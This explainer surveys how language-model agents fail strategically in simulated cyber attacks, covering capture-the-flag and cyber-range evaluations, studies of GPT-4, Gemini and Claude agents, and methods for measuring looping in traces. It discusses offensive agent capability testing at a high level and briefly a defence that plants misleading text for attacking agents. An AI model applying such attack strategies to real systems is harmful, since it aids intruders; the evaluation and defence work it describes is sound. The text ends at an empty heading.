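# Strategic reasoning limits of language models in offensive cyber evaluations

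## What are generic tactics and looping in a simulated attack?

Companies that develop large language models, and government institutes that check their work, test how well a model can break into computer systems. They use practice targets that hold nothing of value, and aim to estimate how much the model could help a real attacker. Evaluators record whether the model reached its goal. They can also read the trace, the full record of the model's reasoning, commands and results in one run, to see where it went wrong.

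In these traces, a model may fall back on generic tactics, meaning standard moves from common attack playbooks that it picks without considering the particular target. It may also loop, retrying small variants of an approach after the evidence suggests it won't work. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) reported both behaviors in a Google model. Both are failures of strategy, because the model has the tools and knowledge it needs but chooses badly among them.

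### Agents and their practice targets

A language model on its own only produces text. To act on a computer, it needs a scaffold, the software that supplies its tools, memory, instructions and limits. The model and scaffold together make an agent, which works in a loop. In the set-up that Rodriguez and colleagues used at Google DeepMind, a controller program gave the model a description of the task, and the model replied with a command. The controller ran the command in the test environment and returned the output, and the model chose its next command. This continued until the model solved the task or reached the limit of 30 interactions, each with one command. Other evaluators set a token budget instead, which caps how many tokens (words or pieces of words) the model may read and write in one run.

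According to *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), when a command fails in this loop, the scaffold adds the failed call and any message the computer printed to the transcript, then prompts the model to continue. Until the transcript grows too long for the model to read at once, the agent can usually see its earlier failures when it picks the next step, though it may not draw the right conclusion from them.

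The most common practice target is the capture-the-flag challenge (CTF), a security puzzle in which the agent must exploit a weakness to recover a hidden string, the flag. CTFs are easy to score because the agent either recovers the flag or doesn't. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* that designers build CTFs to be solvable, with a single path to the goal, while a real system may have no exploitable weakness. This difference matters for judging strategy, because failure in a CTF means the agent missed something, while failure on a real network may only mean that the defences were good.

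CTFs also test skills one at a time. A cyber range is a simulated network in which an agent can attempt a whole attack, moving from machine to machine. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a range named "The Last Ones" that has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of an entire corporate network. The institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. On a range, a bad choice at step 4 can use up the effort needed for step 20. The institute also says that its ranges have no defenders and don't penalize an agent for setting off an alarm. Clumsy repetition therefore uses up time and tokens but never gets the agent caught.

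### Searching widely, then following a lead

Penetration tests are the human counterpart of these exercises. In a penetration test, people are authorised to try to break into a system to find its weaknesses. The *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides the work into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. In discovery, the testers find out which machines and services exist and compare them with lists of known flaws. In the attack phase, they try to exploit what they found. In most tests they look for combinations of flaws, since a single flaw rarely gives full access. They often learn something new about the network from a partial success, so NIST draws an arrow from attack back to discovery.

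Deng and colleagues describe this pattern as a search that starts broad and then goes deep. The tester surveys everything that might be open to attack, then picks a promising path and follows it. Throughout, the tester has to decide whether to continue, drop the path, or fit a new finding into the plan. One mistake is premature commitment, which means settling on one line of attack before examining the alternatives. An agent can also make the opposite mistake and keep surveying without ever attacking.

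NIST says that if an attack on one vulnerability proves impossible, the tester should try another. Most of the difficulty is in establishing that an attack is impossible. One error message seldom proves it, and even thirty may not if they all come from the same typing mistake.

### Why attackers use playbooks

Testers and attackers rarely start from nothing. Two catalogues organise much of what the security profession knows about how attacks proceed.

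The older and coarser one is the kill chain, which Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, developed at the defence company Lockheed Martin. Rodriguez and colleagues call it the Cyberattack Chain. It divides an intrusion into seven stages:

1. Reconnaissance: choosing and researching a target.
2. Weaponisation: packing malicious code into a carrier, such as a document.
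3. Delivery: getting the carrier to the target.
4. Exploitation: making the code run.
5. Installation: leaving something behind that keeps access open.
6. Command and control: opening a channel back to the attacker.
7. Actions on objectives: doing what the attacker came for, typically stealing data.

The paper's argument depends on an attack being a "chain". An attacker must get through every stage, so a defender who blocks any one of them stops the attack.

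MITRE ATT&CK is more detailed. It is a catalogue of what attackers have done, maintained by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. MITRE's *Get Started* describes tactics as the reasons for an action and techniques as the ways of carrying it out. For example, sending a tailored email with a malicious attachment is a technique for the tactic of gaining a first foothold. "Generic tactics" uses "tactics" in the everyday sense of moves, which are techniques in ATT&CK's terms. The first public release, in May 2015, had 96 techniques under 9 tactics. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for company networks in version 20, dated 13 October 2026.

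Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018) explain in *MITRE ATT&CK* that most of its entries come from publicly reported incidents, which keeps out theoretical techniques that are too difficult or not useful enough for attackers to bother with. A technique from this catalogue has therefore usually been tried on a real target by someone who found it worthwhile. Organisations also repeat the same mistakes. NIST notes that badly configured security settings, especially insecure defaults, are usually easy to exploit, so it makes sense for an attacker to check for them first.

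Playbooks also save money. Hutchins and colleagues argue that attackers have to reuse tools and infrastructure to make an intrusion economical, but that every reuse is a liability because a defender who has seen a tool once can learn to recognise it. That risk hardly arises on a range with no defenders.

A catalogue of attack techniques like ATT&CK doesn't cover the specifics of the system under attack. Strom and colleagues say that it records known behaviour and was never meant as a checklist, and that most incidents never become public. An attacker can use it to decide where to look first, but if that fails, the next idea has to come from clues in the target itself, such as an odd file name or a service that responds when it shouldn't. A generic tactic becomes a fault when an agent sticks to it with such clues in plain view. The same command can be a generic tactic in one run and a choice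 suited to the target in another, depending on why the agent picked it.

### A box with ten clues

An invented puzzle illustrates both habits without any hacking. A box has a keypad and a four-digit code, and ten clue cards lie beside it. An agent has thirty tries. After each wrong try, a display shows how many of the digits entered occur anywhere in the code.

Two agents both open with 1234, because people often choose it. The display reads 0.

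The first agent decides it had the right digits in the wrong order. It tries 4321, 2143 and 3412, and the display reads 0 each time. It then tries similar codes, 1122, 1212 and 2244, and gets more zeros. After thirty tries the box is still shut, and the agent has not used any cards.

The second agent infers from the zero that the code contains no 1, 2, 3 or 4. That leaves six possible digits for each of the four places, so only 6 × 6 × 6 × 6 = 1,296 of the 10,000 possible codes remain. The agent then turns to the cards, one of which gives the owner's date of birth, 12 March 1943. It rules out the obvious codes from that date, 1203 and 1943, without trying them, because both contain excluded digits. Another card suggests counting the books on each shelf, starting at the top, and the shelves hold 7, 5, 9 and 6. None of these digits has been excluded, so the agent enters 7596 and the box opens.

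Both agents reasonably began with 1234, a generic tactic that used only one of thirty tries and ruled out 8,704 codes when it failed. The first agent went wrong on its second try, 4321, which was already impossible, and all its later tries came from the same excluded set. The second agent would not have been looping even if the book count had also failed, because it had changed its hypothesis in response to what it saw.

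A program that searched the first agent's trace for repeated commands would find none, because no two codes were alike. For this reason, researchers have defined looping in different ways. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) separates "repetitive action", in which the agent makes the same tool call with identical arguments for three or more turns in a row, from "stagnant reasoning", in which it reuses a plan after the plan has failed. The two do not always occur together. "Model E" showed repetitive action in 28.9% of samples and stagnant reasoning in 55.3%, while "Model F" showed them in 12.4% and 3.6%. In one stagnant run, the agent kept announcing that it was giving up.

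*Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026) uses a third definition. Its agent worked on a Lockbox, a real mechanical puzzle with joints to move, and the researchers counted a loop whenever a sequence of three or more actions appeared at least twice in one trial. The agent often broke out of its loops, but frequently only after wasting so many moves that it ran out before solving the puzzle. This definition covers repetition that a count of consecutive repeats would miss. It would also include an agent that had good reason to go back to the same three joints because something else had moved in the meantime. The first agent's guessing at the keypad fits "stagnant reasoning" best, and so does the looping that evaluators of cyber attacks have described, in which the agent changes the details but keeps trying the same idea.

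### Failures that look similar

An agent can fail to open the box for reasons unrelated to generic tactics or looping. It might work out 7596 but type a hyphen in the middle, which the keypad rejects. This is wrong syntax, an execution failure, because the plan was right. The agent might also lack knowledge. If the decisive card is in Morse code and the model never learned Morse, strategic sense can't make up for that. It might lose context by counting the books early on, then filling its transcript with other work until it no longer has the count when it needs it. Or the model might refuse because the box could belong to somebody else, in which case its score reflects its training in what to decline and is weak evidence of its skill with locks.

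Deng and colleagues make a similar distinction when they read traces of failed penetration tests. If the agent states a correct approach and then issues a malformed command, they record a capability gap. If it has already used the necessary tools successfully in the same session but still cannot complete the task, they record a planning or state-management failure. This second category includes both lost context and premature commitment. The two arguably belong apart, because an agent that forgets a password needs better notes, while one that never looks for another way in needs better judgement.

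In practice the categories overlap. An agent that mistypes a good command may wrongly conclude that the approach is hopeless and abandon it. Another may keep varying a bad approach because it knows no other. These failures look the same from the outcome alone, so distinguishing them requires reading the trace, though the trace doesn't always show which one occurred.

### When persistence is right

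An attacker can make many similar attempts in a row without looping. Password cracking, for example, works by repetition. NIST describes programs that try the words in a dictionary, then variations on those words, and, as a last resort, every possible combination of characters up to a certain length, which can take months. Each failure rules out one candidate without weakening the reason to keep searching.

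The test for looping is whether new evidence should have changed the plan. If the box had no display, a failed 1234 would rule out only 1234, so 4321 would be a legitimate next guess for the first agent. Working through codes this way would still be a poor strategy, because thirty different guesses cover 0.3% of the possibilities while ten clues go unused. But the fault would be generic tactics, since the agent would not be ignoring an answer it had received. Repeating an identical command can also be reasonable, for instance if the server was still starting up on the first try.

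Hutchins and colleagues describe an intruder whose persistence was sound. The intruder made repeated attempts on one organisation over several months. In December the defenders blocked the delivery and discovered a previously unknown exploit in the process. In March the intruder sent the same exploit, packaged differently and by a different route, and evaded the detection that had worked before. Another defence stopped this attempt, but the intruder had correctly recognised that the first one failed at delivery. They therefore changed the delivery and kept the exploit, which had never had a chance to run.

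Giving up too early is also a mistake. A tester who drops every lead at the first error will try many leads without getting in through any of them. How many failures should justify moving on depends on the time and effort another attempt would take and how likely the alternatives are to work. The number of attempts in a trace is therefore little evidence by itself of whether the agent moved on at the right time. A reader also has to know what each failure revealed to the agent and whether it had another route available then.

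## What did the first evaluations report?

The claim that models fall back on generic tactics or get stuck in loops comes from an evaluation Google DeepMind published in March 2025, in which Rodriguez and colleagues tested one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash experimental. Other researchers had noticed parts of the same pattern in GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard in 2023, and in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. Newer models outperform all of these and succeed on harder tests, so the early scores don't show what current models can do. The descriptions of how the early models failed are still useful as hypotheses to test on newer ones.

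### Fifty unpublished challenges

The DeepMind team wanted to know where AI could make cyber attacks cheaper. They drew on records of well-known intrusions and on more than 12,000 cases of attempted AI use in cyber attacks that Google's Threat Intelligence Group had catalogued. From these they chose representative types of attack, such as phishing and malware, and looked for bottlenecks, the stages that had long depended on human ingenuity, specialised skill or slow manual work. A model that could take over one of these stages would make the attack much cheaper.

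The team then tested the skills that those stages require, using 50 new CTF challenges from Pattern Labs, a company that builds security evaluations. They avoided public challenges because these may be in a model's training data, along with the solutions. Using new challenges strengthens any claim about strategy, because a model can't recall a published solution and has to work out an approach or fall back on a general habit. However, 18 of the challenges were variants of the other 32, so they were not all independent.

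In some challenges, the agent had to find and exploit a flaw in a single service, machine, program or protocol. In others, it had to complete an operation without alerting monitoring software. In the broadest challenges, it worked in a simulated network of several machines and had to form a plan and adapt it as the situation changed.

For each challenge, the model received a goal, a description of the environment and instructions for using a shell, a program that runs typed commands. The model could use up to 30 commands per challenge, and the scaffold included error handling to help it recover from failed ones. The team counted a success if the flag appeared anywhere in a command, its output or the model's text. An agent that followed a good plan but failed at the last command therefore received the same score as an agent that never had a plan.

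The model solved 11 of the 50. Experts had set the difficulty levels by judgement and by comparison with public challenges.

| Difficulty | What the challenge required | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Strawman | Following simple orders | 2 of 2 |
| Easy | Exploiting a common weakness in a new but not well-hidden setting | 4 of 8 (50%) |
| Medium | Several steps, such as combining weaknesses | 4 of 28 (14%) |
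| Hard | Combining different kinds of insight, with a demanding implementation | 1 of 12 (8%) |

The team also grouped the results into four skill areas. The model scored highest, at 40%, in operational security, which includes hiding an intrusion and keeping access to a machine. It scored lowest, at 6.25%, in vulnerability exploitation, where the team often blamed failures on generic strategies. They concluded that the model could not carry out a complete attack or give significant help with a serious one.

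### What the team said about strategy

Rodriguez and colleagues sorted the most common failures into two clusters, one of which they called "long-range syntactic accuracy". The model often made simple mistakes in its commands, such as choosing the wrong option or inventing a parameter, and longer tasks had more chances for such mistakes.

They called the other cluster "strategic reasoning over attack strategies", meaning the ability to devise and plan new attacks. They wrote that the model tended to "default to generic attack strategies" and sometimes got stuck in a loop of "trying subtle variants of the same strategies". They thought this could help explain the low scores on the harder challenges, which in their view required creativity.

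The team described this as a tendency and offered it as only part of the explanation for the low scores. The model did solve four medium challenges and a hard one. The team gave no figures, so a reader can't tell whether the model looped on three of the 39 unsolved challenges or on thirty. They also didn't define "generic", which matters because a standard move is often the right one to try first.

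### Other explanations for the same scores

Gemini's scores fell as the challenges got harder, but the harder challenges also took more steps. The solve rates alone therefore can't show whether the drop came from a lack of creativity or an accumulation of small errors. Suppose a medium challenge takes three times as many steps as an easy one, and each step is equally likely to go right. A model that solves 50% of the easy challenges would then solve 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5% of the medium ones, close to the real figure of 14%. The factor of three is invented, so the match isn't evidence of why Gemini's scores fell.

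The small errors also make loops harder to identify. An agent might choose a suitable approach but invent a parameter. When the command fails, it changes the parameter, then the order of the options, and so on for ten turns. Someone reading the trace could reasonably call this a loop of subtle variants, although the agent's real problem is that it doesn't know how to use the tool. Rodriguez and colleagues did not explain how they distinguished such cases from failures of strategy. Deng, Liu and others based their 2026 study of traces on that distinction.

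The limit of 30 commands also makes the results harder to interpret. An agent that spends ten commands surveying the target has twenty left for everything else. With so few, trying the standard moves first is a defensible plan, and the run may end before the agent would have tried something more original. A run that stops at 30 commands can't show whether the model would eventually have changed course or kept trying variants of the same idea.

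The design of the challenges may also have encouraged repetition. In challenges meant to measure exploitation by itself, the team restricted the agent to one target and minimized other ways of reaching the goal, such as stealing a password. This left a stuck agent with fewer options. It could still look for a different flaw in the same service, so the restriction doesn't explain every loop. But exploitation, the area with the lowest score, was probably also the area with the fewest alternatives.

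The observation is credible, since the team had the traces and no obvious reason to invent the behaviour. How much the behaviour lowered the scores is unknown. A test of one model also can't show whether the behaviour is common to language models or specific to Gemini 2.0 Flash. The earlier studies help with this question because they used other models and set-ups.

### Brute force and deadlocks in 2023

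Two years before the DeepMind evaluation, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *PENTESTGPT*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Bard on 13 practice machines from HackTheBox and VulnHub, two penetration-testing training platforms. They split the attack on each machine into steps, 182 in all, to credit partial progress. The models could not run commands themselves, so a human expert typed in whatever the model suggested and reported the result. The expert was told not to add ideas or correct the model's errors, except in commands written for a different version of a tool.

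Each trial continued until the model succeeded or reached a deadlock, with no 30-command limit.

GPT-4 did best, breaking into 5 of the 13 machines and completing 95 of the 182 steps. Bard broke into two machines and GPT-3.5 into one. No model broke into either of the two hard machines. Such machines often contain services that look vulnerable but don't provide a way in. Testers call these rabbit holes, and anyone who follows the first promising lead too far can lose a lot of time in them.

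The clearest sign of generic tactics was how often the models suggested brute force, which means trying one password after another. The researchers compared each model's suggestions with the standard solution and counted those that fell outside it. Brute force was the most common, with 235 suggestions, compared with 81 for using published vulnerabilities. The researchers suspected that the models had learned this from incident reports, which often mention password guessing.

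This count is harsh because it relies on a solution the model didn't have. A human tester would also try some things that turn out to be unnecessary, and the researchers acknowledged that professionals often prioritize several of the other techniques on the list. The evidence of generic tactics is stronger for brute force, because the models typically recommended it for every service that required a password, whatever the target looked like.

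The researchers then built a tool, also called PentestGPT, which added a planning system to the models. It still prioritized brute force over searching for vulnerabilities. A human tester might make brute force less generic by using information found on the target to draw up a short list of likely passwords. PentestGPT could collect names from a website, but it failed to guide the tester in turning them into such a list.

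The second habit Deng and colleagues reported was a preference for depth over breadth. The models concentrated on whatever had come up most recently and seldom turned to another target until they had exhausted the current one. On a machine called Hackable II, getting in required using two services together. GPT-4 found the weakness in one but never connected it with the other. This looks like premature commitment, but forgetting also contributed. As a session grew, the models lost earlier results, including ones that might have given them reason to return to another service.

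The researchers also recorded why trials failed. They coded 285 causes over 195 trials, so some trials had more than one.

| Cause of failure | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Bard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost the context of the session | 25 | 18 | 31 | 74 |
| Generated a false command | 23 | 12 | 20 | 55 |
| Deadlock operations | 19 | 10 | 16 | 45 |
| Misread the output of a scan | 13 | 9 | 18 | 40 |
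| Misread source code | 16 | 11 | 10 | 37 |
| Could not craft a working exploit | 11 | 15 | 8 | 34 |

"Deadlock operations" made up 45 of the 285 causes, or 16%. An agent that has run out of ideas is deadlocked even if it never repeats itself, so this figure doesn't measure how often agents looped. A deadlock can also result from another cause in the table. The researchers described models that focused on one service, forgot what they had found elsewhere and got stuck as a result. A coder could count such a trial as lost context, a deadlock or both.

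With that caution, the table suggests that strategy was only one of several problems. Lost context and false commands were both more common than deadlocks. GPT-4, the strongest of the three models, had the fewest deadlocks, which made up 13% of its coded causes compared with 18% for GPT-3.5. Difficulty crafting working exploits made up a larger share of GPT-4's causes, at 20%. The DeepMind team later also reported both command errors and poor strategy in a newer model that typed its own commands.

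### Matching openings in 2024

The 2024 evidence came from a study of defence, *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*, in which Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) tested a system that plants misleading text for an attacking agent to read. As a baseline, they also let agents attack machines without the defence. They used three scaffolds, two with both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and one with GPT-4o only. Each of the five combinations made ten attempts on each of three machines, with a limit of 30 rounds. A round could contain several commands, so this limit was looser than DeepMind's.

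The agents' first steps were "consistent across all runs". They scanned the machine to see which services it offered, then "almost deterministically" targeted the one they judged most likely to be vulnerable. They kept arriving at this plan even with different scaffolds and models from two companies, although models choose their words partly at random and ten attempts could have produced ten different plans.

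The shared opening worked well. The agents succeeded in 134 of the 150 undefended runs, and on two of the three machines they needed only about four to six rounds on average. A competent human would also survey a target and then try its weakest-looking service. An agent that changed its opening each time just for variety would probably have done worse.

Pasquini and colleagues also reported that two of the agents sometimes misjudged how to get into a service, for example by guessing passwords when it accepted anonymous logins. The agents, which ran on models older than the one DeepMind tested, then gathered more information before trying again instead of looping. This suggests that an agent with a predictable opening can still respond to evidence afterwards.

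But it was easy to recover on these machines. HackTheBox labels all three "very easy", and the researchers picked them because the agents could already break into them reliably. The service that looked weakest usually was the way in, so an agent that returned to it with better information was usually right to do so. The researchers therefore could not observe whether the agents would have given up on a service that looked weak but led nowhere.

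## How can a failure of strategy be measured?

Evaluators usually report a solve rate, the share of tasks on which an agent reached the goal. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) does this too, but its *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* warns that using this rate alone can obscure important nuances. Suppose three agents each solve four tasks out of ten. On the other six, one guesses passwords until its budget runs out, another picks good approaches but mistypes its commands, and the third is still making progress when it hits the command limit. All three have a solve rate of 40%, but only the first failed because of its strategy.

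A success can also hide poor strategy. An agent may waste twenty turns on an approach that can't work before it finds the right one by chance, or it may remember a published solution. Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, point out that a final score obscures the strategies an agent discarded and the times it corrected course. To find those, evaluators have to read the traces or compare many runs of the same task.

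### Reading traces by hand

The most direct method is for a person to read each trace and categorize the failure. In *Big Enough to Break Out*, Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues (2026) did this for two versions of PentestGPT. They used Kimi K2.5 with the older version, which needs a person to type in the commands, and Claude Opus 4.8 with the newer, autonomous version.

Two of their categories describe strategy failures. "Fixation" means looping. "Failure to identify the solution path" means the agent has the relevant findings but doesn't combine them to work out the next step. Forgotten results, invalid commands and misread output fall into other categories.

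Such categories depend on a rule for what counts as a new approach. When Lovelace and colleagues decided whether a run had stalled, they did not count a change of username, file path, word list or command option as a new approach. Under this rule, the agent that typed 4321 and 2143 into the keypad would be treated as repeating the same approach. The rule could also penalise good work, such as replacing a standard password list with one built from names found on the target.

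The researchers also excluded runs that ended because of something other than the agent's reasoning, such as a crash, a refusal, or a budget that ran out while the agent was still progressing. This avoids one of the problems with DeepMind's 30-command limit, but someone still has to judge whether the agent was progressing.

Hindsight bias is harder to remove. A coder who knows the solution will immediately see the decisive clue in a trace, and may blame the agent for missing something that a competent tester would also have missed.

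A second person can code the same traces independently to show how much the labels depend on the coder. The percentage of matching labels can be misleading when the behaviour is rare. If two coders each label 5% of traces as loops at random, they will still agree on about 90.5% of traces, nearly always that there was no loop. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If the two coders instead agree on 95% of traces, kappa is (0.95 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905), or about 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Even a high kappa doesn't rule out shared mistakes, such as those caused by hindsight when both coders have read the solution.

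### Letting software read the traces

Few evaluators have the resources for experts to read thousands of long traces. AISI worked with Meridian Labs to build Inspect Scout, an open-source tool that runs "scanners" over traces. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout*, a scanner can search for fixed patterns or use a language model to interpret the text. To detect looping, a pattern scanner could count identical commands, while a model could judge whether the agent had changed its plan.

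AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* recommends reading some traces by hand before designing a scanner, then checking a sample of the scanner's results against human labels. One person can check an objective question, such as whether the agent wrote valid code, but several people may be needed for a subjective one, which usually includes whether an agent should have abandoned a plan.

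Transect, which AISI released in October 2026, builds on Scout. It places events, token use and labels on one timeline, and links each label to the part of the trace it is based on. Some scanners only extract recorded facts, such as when the agent's transcript was shortened to fit the context window. Others use one or more language models to classify what the agent was doing.

Pilditch and colleagues demonstrated Transect on a research task, not a cyber attack. A Claude Opus 4.7 agent had to produce a machine-learning paper. The same model then read each of the agent's 580 main outputs five times, each time labelling it as one of ten research activities or "Other". All five labels agreed for 474 outputs (82%). Only two outputs received the label "hypothesising", compared with 56 for "reflecting".

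Pilditch and colleagues caution that when the scanner finds few new ideas, it may have missed some that came up in the middle of other work, because it gave each output a single label. They also stress that stable labels aren't necessarily correct, since a judge can make the same mistake five times. A judge that is the same model as the agent may also apply the same standard for a sensible plan. The demonstration therefore shows how an evaluator could check a cyber trace for a lack of new ideas, but not how accurate the tool would be.

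*PentestJudge* (2025) applies the approach to hacking by using a language model to judge a penetration-testing agent against a rubric that breaks the judgement into smaller requirements. An evaluator can then check whether the agent was stealthy or kept the target stable, as well as whether it got in. Each answer still needs checking against human judgement.

### Counting repeated actions

Repetition is easier to measure than poor judgement, and a program can count it without a judge. *DeLoop* (2026) counts a step as looping when the agent repeats an earlier tool call with identical arguments and gets the same result. In one example, an agent searching a grid for servers didn't mark a server as visited, so its search kept returning the same coordinates. Like any search for identical commands, this measure misses the keypad agent.

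Lovelace and colleagues used both a strict and a loose count. The strict count included only tasks that the agent repeated with the same objective. The loose count included every return to a part of the target that the agent had already examined, even for a new reason. They reviewed the cases in between by hand.

Another option is to compare the agent's reasoning from one turn to the next. The "stagnant reasoning" measure in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* flags consecutive pieces of reasoning with a Jaccard similarity above 75%. Jaccard similarity is the number of items, such as words, that two sets share, divided by the number of distinct items across both.

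Suppose an agent writes, "Next I will look for a weakness in the web server," and on the next turn repeats the sentence with "mail" in place of "web". The two sentences share 10 of their 12 different words, a similarity of 83%, so the measure flags a loop even though the agent has moved to a new target. If the second sentence had instead been "The web server must have some flaw, so let me keep searching," the two would share only 3 of 20 words, or 15%. The measure would then miss that the agent was sticking to its plan in different words.

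Some researchers count changes of direction instead. The survey *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026) treats a higher rate of backtracking, along with dropping unpromising branches, as a sign that an agent can stop pursuing an approach that isn't working. But an agent that abandons every lead after one error would also backtrack often. Neither a low repetition count nor a high backtracking rate shows that the agent changed course for a good reason.

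### Finding where a long run breaks down

Evaluators can use milestones to credit an agent for partial progress, as Deng and colleagues did in their 2023 study. Lovelace and colleagues wrote checklists of steps for two of their machines, basing each on at least two independent published solutions. They gave credit only when command output or other direct evidence confirmed a step, and they accepted other valid routes. The older PentestGPT system completed about half the steps even on the machines it never solved.

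Milestone scoring measures how far an agent got, but not how well it chose its actions. An agent that reaches step 5 directly gets the same credit as one that reaches it after thirty wasted attempts. An evaluator can also blame a missed milestone on the wrong skill, because the agent may never have had a chance to use that skill.

Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Beyond End-to-End Success* by identifying the first point in each task at which an agent could use the skill under test. They call reaching that point "exposure", and report how many runs reached it and how many of those then succeeded.

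In the main task, the agent had to find a value generated for that run, complete a series of other actions, and then use the value to get the final result. The task was meant to test whether an agent could carry information forward. Each run had a limit of 90 commands and 120 model turns.

Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in all 15 of its runs and Gemini 2.5 Flash in only 5 of 15. Flash found the value in only six runs and succeeded in five of those. In nine of its ten failures it never found the value, so its low solve rate is not good evidence that it was bad at remembering or reusing information.

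The traces suggested a reason. In one failed run, Flash kept trying to log in to a remote-login service instead of exploring the web services, where it could have learned about the value. Other failed runs looked similar. A person labeling the runs might well have called this looping and not analyzed it further.

Shao and colleagues instead tested what was blocking the model. They ran the same task three times from each of 92 new starting configurations. The agent received a hint in one run, a message of the same length with no useful information in another, and no message in the third. The hint was about which services used the web protocol and which offered remote login, but it didn't reveal the value or where to find it. Comparing the hint with the uninformative message separates the effect of the information from the effect of being interrupted.

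The researchers then repeated the experiment with Gemini 3.7 Flash, keeping the task, messages and limits unchanged.

| Result | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Found the value after the hint | 83 of 87 (95.4%) | 72 of 91 (79.1%) |
| Found the value after the uninformative message | 57 of 87 (65.5%) | 90 of 91 (98.9%) |
| Finished the task once it had found the value, all conditions | 205 of 210 (97.6%) | 90 of 249 (36.1%) |

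The hint clearly helped Gemini 2.5 Flash. In 32 pairs of runs, only one of the two runs found the value, and in 29 of those pairs it was the run with the hint. Missing information about the services therefore explained much of what looked like stubbornness. But a better strategist might have tried the web services without the hint, so the experiment doesn't settle whether the obstacle was a gap in knowledge or in strategy.

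The same hint had the opposite effect on Gemini 3.7 Flash, making the newer model less likely to find the value. Most of its failures came after it had found the value. The study does not establish why. The researchers kept their original scaffold, which capped each reply at 1,024 tokens, so some of these later failures may reflect a poor fit between the scaffold and the newer model. An evaluator can't assume that a diagnosis made on one model holds for its successor.

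Two of the smaller tasks are more directly relevant to looping. One tested whether an agent would abandon a blocked approach for a fallback. Both Gemini 2.5 models succeeded in all 30 runs, including those in which the original approach worked. The other task gave an ambiguous result for the preferred approach, to see whether the agent would retry. In 20 runs, no agent reached a second ambiguous result, and those that received the first generally switched to something else. So these models could change course when a workable alternative was available, but the tasks are too easy to show what they would do if they had to come up with the alternative themselves.

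### Comparing plans across repeated runs

A single trace can show that an agent stuck to one idea during a run, but not whether it would choose that idea every time. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Erdem (2026) tested this by running each of four models 100 times against the same honeypot, a decoy system built to be attacked. The runs took place from 26 to 29 March 2026 and were limited to 25 steps each.

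The honeypot had three deliberately weak services: a web shop with a database flaw, a remote-login service with a weak password, and a file server that let anyone in. The prompt described the work as an authorised penetration test and listed the phases of the attack in order, with the web service first.

At each step, the model labelled its current phase, such as reconnaissance or the attack on the web service. Erdem turned every run into a sequence of these labels and counted the distinct sequences, which he called strategies.

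| Model | Temperature | Runs that exploited all three services | Different phase sequences in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.3 | 85 | 48 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.3 | 56 | 98 |
| qwen2.5-coder:14b | 0.3 | 25 | 69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.0 | 61 | 28 |

Temperature is a setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. Erdem had meant to use 0.3 throughout, but discovered afterwards that his program had sent no setting to Claude, which therefore ran at its default of 1.0. He excludes Claude from the comparison of variety for this reason. He considers Claude's 28 sequences an upper limit, since a higher temperature should produce more variety. However, overloaded servers cut short 39 of Claude's runs, and 32 of those ended almost immediately in nearly the same way. This would lower the count, so 28 may not be an upper limit.

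The server errors also show how a simple automated label can be wrong. Erdem's program recorded them as refusals, and an early draft of the paper reported that Claude refused 42% of the time. When he read the logs, he found no refusals by the model.

Counting distinct attack sequences can overstate how much a model's strategy varies, because two runs that differ only in one extra step of reconnaissance count as two strategies, and longer runs have more chances to differ. Among the three models at the same temperature, GPT-4o-mini had by far the most distinct sequences, nearly one per run, but its runs were also the longest, averaging 24 steps compared with 16 for Gemini and 12 for qwen. Its first attack varied little and was on the file server in 82 of 100 runs. Gemini went to the web service first in 90 runs, which may only mean that it followed the prompt.

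Erdem also measured the entropy of each model's commands, which rises when a model uses many different commands about equally often. GPT-4o-mini again scored highest, at 5.92, and Gemini lowest, at 4.57. This supports the ranking but doesn't show that the extra commands came from different plans.

The scaffold also affected the runs. If three replies in a row began with the same 200 characters, it prompted the model to stop repeating itself. After three steps in a row in the same attack phase, it prompted the model to move on. None of the 400 runs fell into Erdem's category for runs stuck in a loop, but the scaffold was designed to prevent such loops.

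Another weakness is that Erdem's "self-correction rate" counts any new command after a failed one as a correction, even if the approach is the same. The first agent at the keypad would therefore have scored 1.0. Gemini also scored 1.0, but this doesn't establish Erdem's conclusion that it "never repeats a failed approach".

Models that varied their attacks more did not succeed more often here. Of the three models at temperature 0.3, Gemini used the fewest distinct sequences and completed the most break-ins. The honeypot was easy and the prompt laid out a workable order, so an agent gained little by departing from it. As with the practice machines in Pasquini and colleagues' study, it is a fault for agents to share a plan only if that plan often fails.

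*Hackers or Hallucinators?* describes a Reasoning Similarity Score, which aligns the reasoning from separate runs, allowing for differences in pace, and measures how similar it is. The paper treats a score near 1 as a sign of robust decision-making, but an agent that makes the same bad decision every time would also score near 1.

*Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (2025) measures how consistently agents succeed. Its CHECKMATE system succeeded in all three attempts on every task in the comparison, while Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, did so on 75% of them. This consistency is useful to someone who wants a dependable tool, but it doesn't show whether CHECKMATE used one plan or several.

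### What ten attempts can reveal

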